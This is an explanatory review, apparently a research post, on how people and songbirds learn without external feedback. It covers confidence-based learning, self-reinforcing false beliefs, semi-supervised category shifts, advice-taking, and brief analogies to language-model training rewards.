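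In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) also studied young finches learning from a tutor. Their main result, according to Discover Magazine's *What Bird Brains Can Teach Us About Learning a New Skill*, was that the better a bird sang for its age, the more dopamine its brain released. They found that acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, was important too.

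Kasdin and colleagues say that proof of causation will require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables while a bird is learning. Other experiments come close. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) damaged an area that receives auditory input and projects to the dopamine neurons, and the birds learned their songs much less well. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) blocked dopamine signals in adult birds at the start of each song sequence, and the song gradually deteriorated. This shows that birds need dopamine to keep a song, but it is weaker evidence about self-evaluation, because at the start of a sequence the bird has hardly sung anything to evaluate.

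### A standard that does not move with the performance

A young finch uses both a goal, the stored song that stays the same during practice, and an expectation of how close he usually gets to it, which changes as he improves. Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine matched the difference between the present attempt and recent ones better than it matched the distance from the goal.

Suppose the stored syllable has a pitch of 700 hertz and a young bird usually misses it by 60. An attempt at 650 hertz misses by only 50, which is better than he expected, so he strengthens it. Weeks later his target is still 700 hertz, but he usually misses by only 20, so the same attempt is now worse than expected and he weakens it.

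A learner that relies on confidence may have only its own expectation, with nothing to check it against. For example, Guggenmos and colleagues' network stores nothing apart from its weights that could reveal a mistake, and those weights change as it learns.

The bird can also hear the result of his attempt, whereas a person looking at a faint patch perceives only how clear it looked, not whether the answer was right. The bird's evaluation is therefore not confidence in the strict sense. The tutor does not judge his attempts, so he gets no external feedback. But he still relies on outside information, because the tutor's song gave him the standard before he began to practice.

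In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) modelled how a memory could produce an error signal. While a simulated bird listens to its tutor, a network of neurons gradually learns to cancel the sound it expects at each moment. When the bird later sings, correct notes are mostly cancelled, so any large remaining activity marks an error. The researchers used this signal to train a simple program, which learned to copy a tutor's song. They had switched off learning in the network before testing how it responded to wrong notes. If the network had kept learning while the bird practised, it would presumably have learned to cancel the bird's own mistakes too.

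This suggests that to learn reliably without feedback, a learner needs a standard that does not change with its performance. There is good evidence that finches have one. In *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, researchers cut a connection to HVC, a brain region involved in song. This disrupted the birds' copying if it was done before they had memorised the tutor's song, but not if it was done afterwards. Memorising the song and practising to match it are therefore at least partly separate.

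The evidence that learning succeeds because the standard stays fixed is weaker. A direct test would be to alter the stored song during practice and see whether learning then went wrong, but Kasdin and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the brain stores the song or compares it with the bird's own singing. People also improved at the tilt task without an obvious fixed standard, although their memory of the clear practice patches may have served as one. If the same condition applies to language models, they should learn better from a reward that training cannot change, such as an outside check, but this is an inference from birds.

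A fixed standard can also be the wrong one. In *Mind the gap* (2016), Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama describe zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the timing of zebra finch song.

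## How good does the confidence signal have to be?

A finch can compare his singing with a stored song, but someone judging faint or crowded images may have only their own confidence to learn from. Hainguerlot and colleagues used a dot-counting experiment to study how much the quality of that confidence matters for learning.

### Finding a useful cue

The 65 participants came to two sessions four days apart. In both, they saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and decided which had more dots. The researchers set the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71% of the time, and didn't tell participants whether their answers were correct.

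In the learning session, a geometric shape appeared before each of 600 pairs of circles. After one shape, the left circle had more dots 75% of the time; after another, the right circle did; and a third shape predicted nothing. Participants knew there was a left, a right and a neutral cue, but had to work out which shape was which. In the confidence session there were no shapes, and participants rated their confidence in each of 512 answers from 50% to 100%. This let the researchers measure metacognitive efficiency separately from the learning they wanted to predict.

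At the end of the learning session, 35 people identified all three shapes, 27 identified one and 3 identified none. Someone who assigned the three labels at random would get all of them right one time in six and none right one time in three. Since only three people got none right, luck probably explains few of the 35 successes. Metacognitive efficiency averaged 0.97 among these 35 and 0.76 among the other 30 (p = 0.04).

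Some arithmetic shows how confidence could have helped. A person who does not yet use a cue will give the answer it predicts in two situations, when both are right and when both are wrong:

agreement = accuracy × cue validity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − cue validity)

If the person is 71% accurate and the cue is 75% valid, they agree on 0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.25, or about 60%, of trials. A useless cue would give 50%, so the difference is easy to miss. Suppose the person is 90% accurate on the half of the trials where she feels more confident and 52% accurate on the rest, which still averages 71%. Agreement is then 70% in the confident half and 51% in the other, so nearly all the information about the cue is in the confident half.

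Each shape appeared on about 200 trials. The table compares three ways of using them. The last column shows the lead over 50% divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

| How the learner uses her answers | Trials used | Agreement with cue | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every answer equally | 200 | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| Counts only the confident half | 100 | 70% | 4.0 |
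| Recognises and corrects every error | 200 | 75% | 7.1 |

The learner in the second row throws away half of her data and still has better evidence. To do as well without using confidence, she would need about 360 trials for each shape.

The data fit the formula for people who ignored the cues. Participants who failed to identify the shapes were right on 70% of trials, and their answers matched the predictive cues on 60%. Those who succeeded were right on 75% of trials and matched the cues on 68%. They were right more often when a cue was valid (80%) than when it was misleading (66%), so they were using what they had learned.

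### How strong is the link?

People with more accurate confidence might simply have better memories, sharper eyes or more motivation, so Hainguerlot and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for a working-memory test, accuracy in the first 96 trials and several indirect signs of motivation. Metacognitive efficiency still predicted who identified the cues (p = 0.02), as did memory and early accuracy. An efficiency ratio 0.2 higher, roughly the difference between the two groups, was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of identifying the cues (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 1.9).

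The result also does not depend on the meta-d′/d′ ratio, which is less reliable here because 45 of the 65 participants had no responses for at least one combination of stimulus, answer and rating, and the software had to fill the gaps. On a simpler measure, people who identified the cues were 8.9 percentage points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 5.8 points for the others (p = 0.03).

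Other findings are less favourable. Before the researchers added the controls, metacognitive efficiency was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in the learning session (r = −0.02) and with how often people followed the cues (r = −0.03). With the controls, efficiency had a small relationship with accuracy. People whose efficiency ratio was 0.2 higher gave about half a percentage point more correct answers. Lapses of attention might also explain part of the link. Someone who notices that she has looked away will rate her confidence low, which raises her efficiency score, and the experiment did not measure attention separately.

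This is moderate evidence that better confidence judgments go with better learning, but it doesn't establish a minimum standard. If the scores were normally distributed, a random person who identified the cues would have only about a 64% chance of having higher efficiency than a random person who didn't. The poor test-retest reliability that Rahnev found makes the size of the effect harder to estimate. The researchers also compared people who already differed, so they could not show that improving someone's confidence judgments would improve their learning.

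No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* reports that people whose confidence better matched the precision of their predictions learned faster. But they were learning from feedback, so the result shows that accurate confidence is useful alongside feedback, not that it can replace feedback.

### Counting the same evidence twice

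*Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making* (Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen, 2018) is the closest thing to a replication. Three people judged whether dots were drifting left or right, in 485 blocks of 15 to 42 trials. In each block, the chance of rightward motion was fixed at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Participants were not told which, and they received no feedback until the block ended. They still came to favour the more common direction, which made them more accurate, and their reported belief about which direction was more common usually changed more after a confident decision.

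This kind of learning can go wrong when the learner's confidence already includes her prior expectation. Suppose a participant has learned to expect rightward motion with probability 0.57, and the dots alone would give her a confidence of 0.70 that they are moving right. Combining the two gives her a confidence of about 0.76. If she uses 0.76 to update her belief about the block, she counts her earlier expectation twice.

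The mistake is easier to see when the dots move at random. The evidence alone would justify 0.50 confidence in "right", but her expectation raises it to 0.57. If she learns from that confidence, she will expect rightward motion even more on the next trial, and a long series of meaningless displays could make her certain. This self-reinforcement could happen even though her confidence on each trial would be reasonable given what she believed.

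The correct method is to learn from the confidence she would have had with no expectation, which Zylberberg and colleagues call counterfactual confidence. For each possible chance of rightward motion, B, the learner updates its probability like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × [B × c + (1 − B) × (1 − c)]

Here c is the counterfactual confidence that the motion was rightward, and ∝ means that the learner rescales the six probabilities to add up to 1. If c is 0.50, the bracket equals 0.50 for every B, so random dots don't change her belief. If she wrongly uses 0.57, the bracket is 0.54 for a block with 80% rightward motion and 0.46 for one with 20%, so her belief shifts toward rightward blocks without any evidence.

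Zylberberg and colleagues found that a model with counterfactual confidence fitted all three participants best. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was 70 units higher than that of a model that ignored confidence and 75 higher than that of one that used ordinary confidence. One awkward result was that, after random dots, people's reported beliefs tended to move in the direction they already favoured. The researchers explain this as a delay in reporting earlier changes of belief, and adding a delay to the model improved its predictions.

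The experiment with the shapes had the same problem. Once participants began to follow a cue, their answers agreed with it more often, and anyone who treated the extra agreement as new evidence would have become too sure of the cue. So a learner needs to know how much of her confidence comes from the present evidence and how much from her earlier conclusions, which good metacognitive sensitivity does not guarantee.

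People who have only their own confidence to go on do not always judge their performance better after more trials. In a second experiment, Rouault and colleagues gave people between 2 and 10 trials on each of two tasks and asked which task they had done better on. When both tasks gave feedback, people were better at choosing the easier one after more trials. When neither did, the number of trials made no detectable difference.

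### Does overconfidence matter?

Constant overconfidence did no harm in the example of the two radiologists. But when Guggenmos and Sterzer (2017) simulated learners like the network in the tilt experiment, the best learner was neither too underconfident nor too overconfident.

The two results are compatible if overconfidence multiplies confidence instead of adding to it. Halving the scaling factor in the original network, for example, would halve both present and expected confidence, so the prediction error would be half as large and the network would learn half as much from the trial. Changing the factor would therefore have the same effect as changing the learning rate. In the simulations, a high learning rate gave quick gains, while a low one allowed better performance in the end. This explanation is an inference from the earlier model's equations, but it gives a reason why both extremes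 could be harmful.

The tilt experiment found no correlation between average confidence and learning, but average confidence could still affect learning. If moderate confidence is best, people at both extremes should learn less, and an ordinary correlation could miss that pattern.

The simulated learner also benefited from random variation. Guggenmos and Sterzer let the connections that processed each stimulus fluctuate, so some versions of the network produced more confidence than others. Confidence prediction errors then strengthened the versions that produced more confidence than usual. Ideally, the fluctuations were large at first and shrank as the learner improved. As with the original network, this works only if the versions that produce more confidence also tend to be more accurate.

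### When confidence follows the popular answer

Often they are not, according to research by Asher Koriat. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that when people face a question with two possible answers, they bring to mind a sample of considerations, choose the answer these favor on balance, and feel confident to the extent that the considerations agree. Since people have similar knowledge and experience, they draw their samples from largely the same pool.

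Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A, and that each person samples seven and goes with the majority. About 87% of people will choose A, and on average 74% of the considerations they sampled will support it. The other 13% will choose B, and on average 61% of the considerations they sampled will support it. People who give the popular answer should therefore be more confident, whether that answer is right or wrong.

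One of Koriat's geography questions is whether Toronto or Venice is farther north. The answer is Venice, but thinking of Canadian winters makes Toronto seem more likely. On a question like this, people who get it wrong should be more confident than those who get it right.

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) found that confidence in answers to general-knowledge questions rose with accuracy when most people chose the correct answer, but was higher for errors when most people chose the wrong one. He called this the consensuality principle. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern when people compared the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, and *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* reports it for problems in formal logic.

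*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the reversal in all 16 experiments it covers. It also reanalyses a memory experiment by Kurdi and colleagues, in which people studied lists of words and later judged whether particular words had been on them. For words that had been on the lists, confidence averaged 72 when people were right and 54 when they were wrong. Some of the other words were lures, new words closely related to the studied ones. For the strongest lures, confidence averaged 58 when people correctly rejected the word and 65 when they wrongly remembered seeing it (p < 0.001).

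The reversal is better established than Koriat's explanation of it. In two similar experiments with lures, people were right 56–57% of the time but were more confident when wrong. A simple rule that confidence follows the majority would not predict this. Other researchers explain the results by what people believe about how their memories work.

Koriat argues that confidence usually seems reliable because people have adapted to their surroundings, so the popular answer to an ordinary question is usually correct. In one comparison of two question sets, people got 72% right when the researchers had sampled the questions representatively and only 53% when they had chosen them informally. In Koriat's own experiment on line lengths, the majority was right on 32 of the 40 pairs and wrong on 8. Someone learning from confidence would receive useful signals on the 32 pairs and misleading ones on the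 8, and couldn't tell from the feeling of confidence which were which. When Koriat chose items that covered the full range of difficulty, confidence followed a U shape, with high confidence both on items that nearly everyone got right and on items that nearly everyone got wrong.

The reversal would ruin the search for a useful cue. Suppose a person is right on only 30% of a set of misleading questions, and on only 20% of the ones she feels confident about. A cue that is valid 75% of the time will agree with 40% of her answers and 35% of her confident ones. From this she should conclude, wrongly, that the cue points to the wrong answer, and focusing on her confident answers would make her more sure of that mistake.

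Hainguerlot and colleagues avoided this problem by using dots. When people compare simple quantities, most of their errors seem to come from random noise in the nervous system, so the errors scatter and tend to come with low confidence. A misleading question, by contrast, pushes many people towards the same error. It should also push one person towards that error repeatedly. In the ten studies in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, confidence predicted both whether people would make the same choice again and whether others would make it.

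### Judging advisers without feedback

Other people could help a learner find such errors, but she first has to decide whom to trust. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people without feedback judge an adviser by how often he agrees with them, and give more weight to the occasions when they felt confident. The paper calls this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

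If a person's errors are independent of an adviser's, the adviser works just like a cue, and the same formula gives how often the two agree. Someone who is 71% accurate will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of trials and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%, a difference of 8 points. On her more confident trials, where she is 90% accurate, she will agree with them on 74% and 58% of trials, a difference of 16 points.

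In the first of three experiments, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and then gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants received feedback on every trial. The better advisers had more influence on people's final answers even in the group without feedback. That group's explicit ratings of the advisers showed a similar but weaker pattern, which was not statistically significant for accuracy (p = 0.07). There was no clear difference between the groups, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed one.

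Agreement is much less informative when people make the same mistakes. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and when all five agree they are right almost 99% of the time. If all five instead repeat what they read in the same newspaper, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. A person who checks an answer by thinking it through again has a similar problem, because both attempts draw on the same knowledge. So do the majority-vote rewards used to train language models, because one model produces all the votes.

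Pescetelli and Yeung created correlated errors in their second experiment, again with 46 people, by setting each adviser's chance of agreeing separately for trials the participant got right and trials she got wrong. Two of the four advisers illustrate this over ten typical trials, of which the participant gets seven right.

| | Accurate adviser who often disagrees | Inaccurate adviser who often agrees |
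|---|---|---|
| Agrees when she is right | 5.5 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 0.5 of 3 | 2.5 of 3 |
| Overall agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The two advisers behave the same way when she is right, but when she is wrong, one usually corrects her and the other usually repeats her mistake.

Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent (p < 0.001), and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far advice changed their answers (p = 0.05), so they may have been slightly better at using good advice than at recognising who gave it. With feedback, accuracy influenced the ratings most, but people still rated advisers somewhat higher for agreeing with them.

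The third experiment tested whether confidence itself mattered. Three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. When participants were right, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with them on 80% of the trials where they were confident and 60% of those where they were unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed 70% of the time in both cases. Of the 48 people analysed, the 23 who got no feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest. Those who got feedback preferred the anti-bias adviser, who was more useful because he agreed with them more often when they were unsure.

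These results only partly support the heuristic. Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser scored clearly higher than the unbiased one, but not clearly higher than the anti-bias one (p = 0.07 on a one-tailed test, which is less strict than the usual two-tailed test). If people were adding up confident agreements, the anti-bias adviser should have scored lowest, but he scored slightly above the unbiased one. The evidence that people reward agreement is stronger than the evidence that they weight it by confidence.

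Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated a population whose members judged one another in this way. When people made independent errors, they learned to trust the more accurate members, although poor performers were worse at telling good advisers from bad. When two groups began with opposite biases and had little feedback, each came to trust its own members more. If people then chose whom to consult based on trust, the biases lasted, and members of a group could strengthen one another's errors. The biases faded quickly with feedback. They also faded without it when people consulted partners at random, because they kept hearing from others who did not share their mistakes.

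## When does practice without feedback strengthen a false belief?

In simulations, people who shared a bias could strengthen one another's errors when they had little feedback. Someone practising alone can also become surer of what she already thinks, even without other people's agreement. In an experiment by Ptasczynski and colleagues, this happened within 15 trials.

### Surer but no better

Sixty-four people each completed 11 blocks, learning the values of five new symbols in each block. They chose between two symbols at a time, rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and then saw on a scratch card how many one-euro coins they had won. Payouts varied so much that people could learn little about a symbol's value from a single card. After 9 to 18 trials, the cards stayed covered, usually for the next 5 to 15 trials. Participants knew that the hidden coins would still count towards their pay.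 They then saw their winnings again for the rest of the block.

Accuracy rose from 63% in the first stage with feedback to 77% in the last. It did not change while the cards were covered (p = 0.73) and people had no new information about the symbols, but their confidence rose (p = 0.002), especially when they chose valuable symbols. Some of the increase may have lasted. Once feedback returned, average confidence was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 in control blocks that had no covered stage and so gave more feedback. The evidence for this difference is weak because the reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-tailed test.

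People also tended to become more consistent when the same two symbols came up again, though this result just missed significance (p = 0.064). Between the first and second time they saw a pair, 19% of participants made the same choice for every repeated pair, compared with 64% between the second and third time. These percentages probably exaggerate the change. Five symbols make ten pairs, so few pairs can have come up three times in 15 trials, and it is easier to be perfectly consistent about a few pairs than about many.

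In the most direct test, participants rated the value of every symbol before and after the covered stage. If their confidence had changed those values, ratings of the good symbols should have risen relative to those of the bad ones, but they did not reliably do so (p = 0.52). Ptasczynski and colleagues point out that many ratings were already at the ends of the scale, and that forgetting would pull them back towards the middle. An exploratory analysis found more of the expected pattern after longer covered stages (p = 0.006), which is what a slow process would produce.

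### What could make people surer?

The researchers compared six models of what happens when someone chooses a symbol and the card stays covered.

| Model | Change in the value of the chosen symbol |
|---|---|
| Static | None |
| Devaluation | − devaluation rate × present value, as if the card had paid nothing |
| Choice | + a fixed amount, however confident the person was |
| Perseveration | None, but the person tends to repeat her last choice between the same two symbols |
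| Specific confidence | + transfer rate × (present confidence − usual confidence in this symbol) |
| General confidence | + transfer rate × (present confidence − usual confidence over all symbols) |

In both confidence models, the learner updates her usual confidence on every trial, with or without feedback. A further equation turns values into choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

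The number β describes how closely a person's choices follow her values. Suppose she values A at 24 euros and B at 21, and β is 0.27, the average in the general confidence model. She has a 69% chance of choosing A. If she then chooses A with 0.20 more confidence than usual, and the transfer rate is 8, her value for A rises by 1.6 euros. The next time she sees the pair, she has a 78% chance of choosing A. The calculation would be the same if B were the better symbol.

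The general confidence model fitted people's choices best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its advantage over the specific confidence model was significant (p < 0.001). The choice model did worse than the perseveration model. The best-fitting devaluation rate was exactly zero for 97% of participants, so they did not treat a covered card as a loss.

Ptasczynski and colleagues had not expected the general model to perform best, because its prediction errors need not shrink to zero. Suppose a participant's confidence is usually 0.80 when she chooses her favourite symbol, 0.40 when she chooses her least favourite, and 0.60 on average over all symbols. If she compared her confidence in each choice with her usual confidence in that symbol, both errors would soon disappear and the values would settle. If she compares it with the overall average instead, each choice of her favourite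 produces an error of +0.20 and raises its value, while each choice of her least favourite produces an error of −0.20 and lowers its value. Seeing the payouts would eventually stop this drift, because an overvalued symbol would pay less than she expected, but she can't make that correction when the payouts are hidden.

The evidence for this particular mechanism is weak. All three models that strengthen a person's own choices predict a small rise in accuracy during the covered stage, but accuracy did not rise. For the confidence models, the predicted rise is at most about one percentage point over ten trials, so the experiment could easily have missed it. The perseveration model correctly predicts flat accuracy but not the growing confidence. Ptasczynski and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun" to choose between the self-reinforcing models, and that effects this small could be false positives.

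If confidence does change values, that conflicts with Leon Festinger's theory that people come to like what they chose because they want to reduce the discomfort of having rejected something good. That discomfort should be greatest after a hard choice, which people make with little confidence, so his theory predicts that hard choices increase liking the most. The confidence models predict the largest increase when a choice feels easy.

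The extra confidence may also have offset some forgetting, which the experiment did not measure separately, so flat accuracy doesn't prove that the confidence was useless. Participants became surer without becoming more accurate, and most of what they became surer of was true. Experiments on categories provide clearer cases of harm.

### When new examples override a lesson

A child may hear an adult name a sheep a few times and then see hundreds of animals that nobody names. Psychologists call the named animals labelled examples and the rest unlabelled examples. *Humans Perform Semi-Supervised Classification Too* (Zhu, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) studied a laboratory version of this with unfamiliar objects that varied along one dimension. Participants learned one example from each of two categories and at first drew the boundary about halfway between them. They then sorted a long series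 of objects without feedback. These objects formed two clusters, separated by a gap some distance from the original boundary, and participants' boundary moved to the gap.

*Can semi-supervised learning explain incorrect beliefs about categories?* (Kalish, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) reports the same shift in three experiments with 88 people. Sorting unlabelled objects also changed which objects people considered most typical of a category and how they remembered the objects in the original lesson. In the third experiment, people who had received very different lessons agreed closely about the boundary after the unlabelled stage, so their agreement was not evidence that the lessons had been right.

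The shift can be large. In a 2012 experiment described in *What causes category-shifting in human semi-supervised learning* (Gibson, Rogers and colleagues, 2015), most participants ended up misclassifying the object they had learned at the start. In other studies, people revised a completely accurate rule even though nobody had told them it was wrong.

A learner can come to hold a false belief by trusting her own answers. Suppose objects vary on a scale from 0 to 100, and a teacher tells her that an object at 35 is an A and one at 55 is a B. She sets her boundary halfway between them, at 45. She then sees many unlabelled objects near 35 or 85, calls the low ones A and the high ones B, and treats those answers as correct. Machine-learning researchers call such answers pseudo-labels. If her idea of a typical B becomes the average of everything she has recently called B, it moves from 55 to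 85, and her boundary moves to 60. She would now call the object at 55 an A, although her teacher told her it was a B.

Whether she has acquired a false belief depends on what defines B. If there are two natural groups with a gap around 60, the teacher's example was unusual or mistaken and her new boundary is better. If the teacher's label defines the category, she has rejected the only fact she knew about B. Unlike the covered scratch cards, unlabelled objects do contain information about how things cluster.

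Gibson and colleagues tested what people take from such objects. They had 49 students classify 50 striped patches with feedback and then 300 without it, and compared the answers with 13 models. The best one described the patches as two overlapping bell curves and let every property of the curves change. It agreed with 70% of people's later answers on average, and was the best match for 71% of the participants. The model repeatedly calculates how likely each unlabelled patch is to belong to each category, and then moves the centres:

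new centre of A = sum of (probability of A × position) / sum of (probability of A)

The probabilities in this formula work much like confidence, although Gibson and colleagues do not describe them that way. A patch that is almost certainly an A counts almost fully towards A's centre, while a doubtful one counts about half towards each category's centre. The patches from the lesson set the starting point but do not enter the sums, which is why the model's categories can later conflict with them.

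### Sheep, goats and a tempting clue

Most people tell sheep from goats by the wool. This often works, but some breeds of goat are woolly. The tail is a better clue, because goats hold theirs up and sheep let theirs hang. Each time someone who relies on wool mistakes a woolly goat for a sheep, she practices the same error.

Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, studied this problem in an experiment. They designed artificial objects with a body that varied smoothly between two striking shapes, like the wool, and small attachments that determined the category, like the tail. In each block of 16 objects, the body and the attachments suggested the same category for 10 objects and opposite categories for 6. Participants' answers to the 6 conflicting objects, which were like woolly goats, showed which feature they were using. Each object appeared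 for only a fifth of a second, to make learning gradual.

In a preliminary study without feedback, 10 of 14 people sorted the objects by body shape and only one sorted them by the attachments. In the main experiment, 156 people received feedback in the first three blocks and none in the remaining seven. In the last four blocks, 27% sorted by the attachments, 27% sorted by body shape, and 46% met neither criterion. The table shows how accuracy changed between the last block with feedback and the ninth block for people who sorted by the attachments and people who sorted by body shape.

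| Change in accuracy without feedback | People who ended up using attachments | People who ended up using body shape |
|---|---|---|
| Improved on objects with conflicting clues | 60% | 21% |
| Did not change on them | 21% | 24% |
| Worsened on them | 19% | 55% |
| Improved on objects with matching clues | 50% | 62% |

Most people who relied on the wrong feature therefore got better at the ordinary objects and worse at the conflicting ones, which could have shown them their mistake. An overall score could hide this. Someone who always goes by body shape gets 10 of 16 objects right, or 62.5%. Suppose she comes to apply this wrong rule more consistently, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on the ordinary objects but falls from 40% to 20% on the conflicting ones. Her overall accuracy rises from 59% to 64%, so practice seems to have helped.

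The percentages in the table exaggerate the difference between the groups because the researchers sorted people by their results in the last four blocks, which include the ninth. A person whose scores vary at random is more likely to land in the successful group if her ninth block happened to go well, and she will then seem to have improved since the third block. Stricter criteria for the groups gave similar results but don't remove this problem.

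A supplementary analysis is more convincing because it used early performance to predict later change. People with high accuracy before the feedback stopped were more likely to improve afterwards, and people with low accuracy were more likely to get worse. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, since unusually good or bad scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But early accuracy did not accurately predict how individuals would change, and people who were already almost perfect tended to get worse.

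People overcame wrong habits when feedback continued. In another group, which had feedback throughout, 53 people learned the categories. Nearly half of them were slow learners who, as a group, scored below chance on the conflicting objects in the third block before recovering.

### How the same rule helps one person and misleads another

Bröker, Love and Dayan simulated the experiment with two models that learn from pseudo-labels. One of them strengthens connections between features and categories. A simplified version shows why the same experience can have opposite effects. Let +1 stand for "woolly", "tail down" and "sheep", and −1 for "smooth", "tail up" and "goat":

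decision value = wool weight × wool + tail weight × tail

A positive value produces the answer "sheep" and a negative one "goat". The model treats its answer as the correct label and learns from the difference:

weight change = learning rate × (pseudo-label − decision value) × feature

In the table, two invented learners see the same woolly goat, without feedback and with a learning rate of 0.1.

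| Step | Learner who relies on wool | Learner who relies on the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Wool weight | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tail weight | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Decision value | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Answer, used as pseudo-label | sheep (+1) | goat (−1) |
| New wool weight | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| New tail weight | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Decision value for the same goat next time | +0.52 | −0.52 |

Both learners are now more confident, and both give more weight to the feature they already preferred. If someone had told the first learner that the animal was a goat, her wool weight would have fallen to 0.46 and her tail weight would have risen to 0.34. After a second correction like that, she would have recognised the animal.

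With pseudo-labels, a doubtful answer changes the weights most, because the decision value is still far from +1 or −1. With confidence prediction errors, an answer that feels less certain than usual becomes weaker. People who learn from confidence prediction errors should therefore be less likely to strengthen a false belief if their mistakes tend to feel doubtful, but neither rule protects people whose mistakes feel certain.

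It is unclear which rule is closer to what people do. In the experiment with symbols, the model that strengthened every choice equally did worse than the confidence models, which is some evidence against pure pseudo-labelling. Bröker, Love and Dayan did not collect confidence ratings, so their experiment shows that people repeated their errors more consistently but not whether they felt surer of them.

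### Wrong when most certain

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each pairing one text by a human with one by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Participants said which text was easier to read, decided which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Only a randomly chosen half of the participants were supposed to find out after each pair whether they were right.

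People who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Over the session, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled with feedback but did not change significantly without it (p = 0.28).

The group without feedback did worst when they felt most certain. At the highest confidence rating they were right less than half the time, and the odds of a correct answer fell by about 13% with each extra point of confidence (p = 0.005). The group with feedback was usually right at the highest rating. Feedback changed when people felt confident, but average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

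A false belief about readability explains part of this. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they assumed that a human had written the more readable text. They also expected AI to write in a formal, static style. Feedback weakened these assumptions. A few people without feedback were wrong almost every time, probably because they stuck to a faulty strategy.

Milička and colleagues found a false belief that survived practice, but they did not show that practice strengthened it. Confidence showed no clear trend during the session, though 17 pairs may be too few to produce one. The danger is that if people learned from confidence like this, their most positive prediction errors would often follow wrong answers, even though more than half of their answers were right. Koriat's misleading questions had a similar effect, but he could collect them only because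 he already knew the answers.

### The snowball account

*Demystifying unsupervised learning* (Bröker, Holt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the same process causes both the improvements and the failures seen in practice without feedback. People strengthen their own predictions, which the review compares to a snowball that grows but keeps its course. The result depends on representation-to-task alignment (unrelated to AI alignment), which is how far a learner's existing way of seeing the items favours the correct answers. For example, someone learning to tell sheep from goats is well aligned with the task if she notices tails but poorly aligned if she notices wool, in which case seeing more sheep and goats without feedback will not help her.

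There is a close parallel in language learning. Young children often say "mouses" because they apply the regular English plural too widely. In one set of experiments, children practised regular plurals without correction. Afterwards, younger children, who still made many mistakes, were worse at irregular plurals, while older children, who knew more of the irregular forms, were better.

Learning foreign speech sounds follows a similar pattern. Adults usually fail to learn to tell two foreign sounds apart just by listening, because they hear both as versions of one sound in their own language. Listening works better if they first get enough feedback, if the speaker exaggerates the difference, or if they only have to move a boundary between sounds they can already tell apart. With artificial languages, people learn simple words from exposure but need feedback to learn complicated grammar.

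In an experiment on a motor skill, people got worse if feedback stopped while they were still making large errors. If it stopped after their errors had become small, they kept the skill or improved. Bröker, Holt and colleagues compare this with learning the violin, where hours of practice with a faulty technique make the fault harder to correct.

The review also covers cases where a person's choices determine what feedback she gets. Someone with a bad first impression of a group may avoid its members and never learn that she was wrong. In experiments on stereotyping, people later misremembered such untested predictions as having come true. A person can therefore become falsely certain in a second way, by mistaking her old guess for external feedback.

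Bröker, Holt and colleagues note that radiologists get feedback during training but much less afterwards, and that research on expertise has not found that experience reliably improves performance. This fits the snowball account, but there are other possible explanations. For example, experienced people may lose motivation or blame their failures on circumstances.

Some findings don't fit the snowball account. Rats that see stimuli before training learn to tell them apart more easily if the stimuli are similar, and sometimes less easily if they are very different. The account predicts the reverse, which is what studies of people find. Bröker, Holt and colleagues suggest that rats stop paying attention to things that have had no consequences, whereas people know they are in an experiment. Students also remember material better after testing themselves, and a meta-analysis found about the same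 benefit with and without feedback. If people strengthened their wrong answers during such tests, feedback should have made more difference. The review suggests that harm to weaker students may have gone unreported, but it has little evidence for this.

### Does alignment predict anything?

The idea of alignment could easily become circular, because one can judge whether a learner was aligned by whether practice helped. Bröker, Holt and colleagues treat good alignment, accurate answers and an easy task as roughly equivalent, since most of the studies they review did not measure how people saw the items. They also expect poorly aligned learners either to get worse or to stay the same, so only an improvement in these learners would count against the theory.

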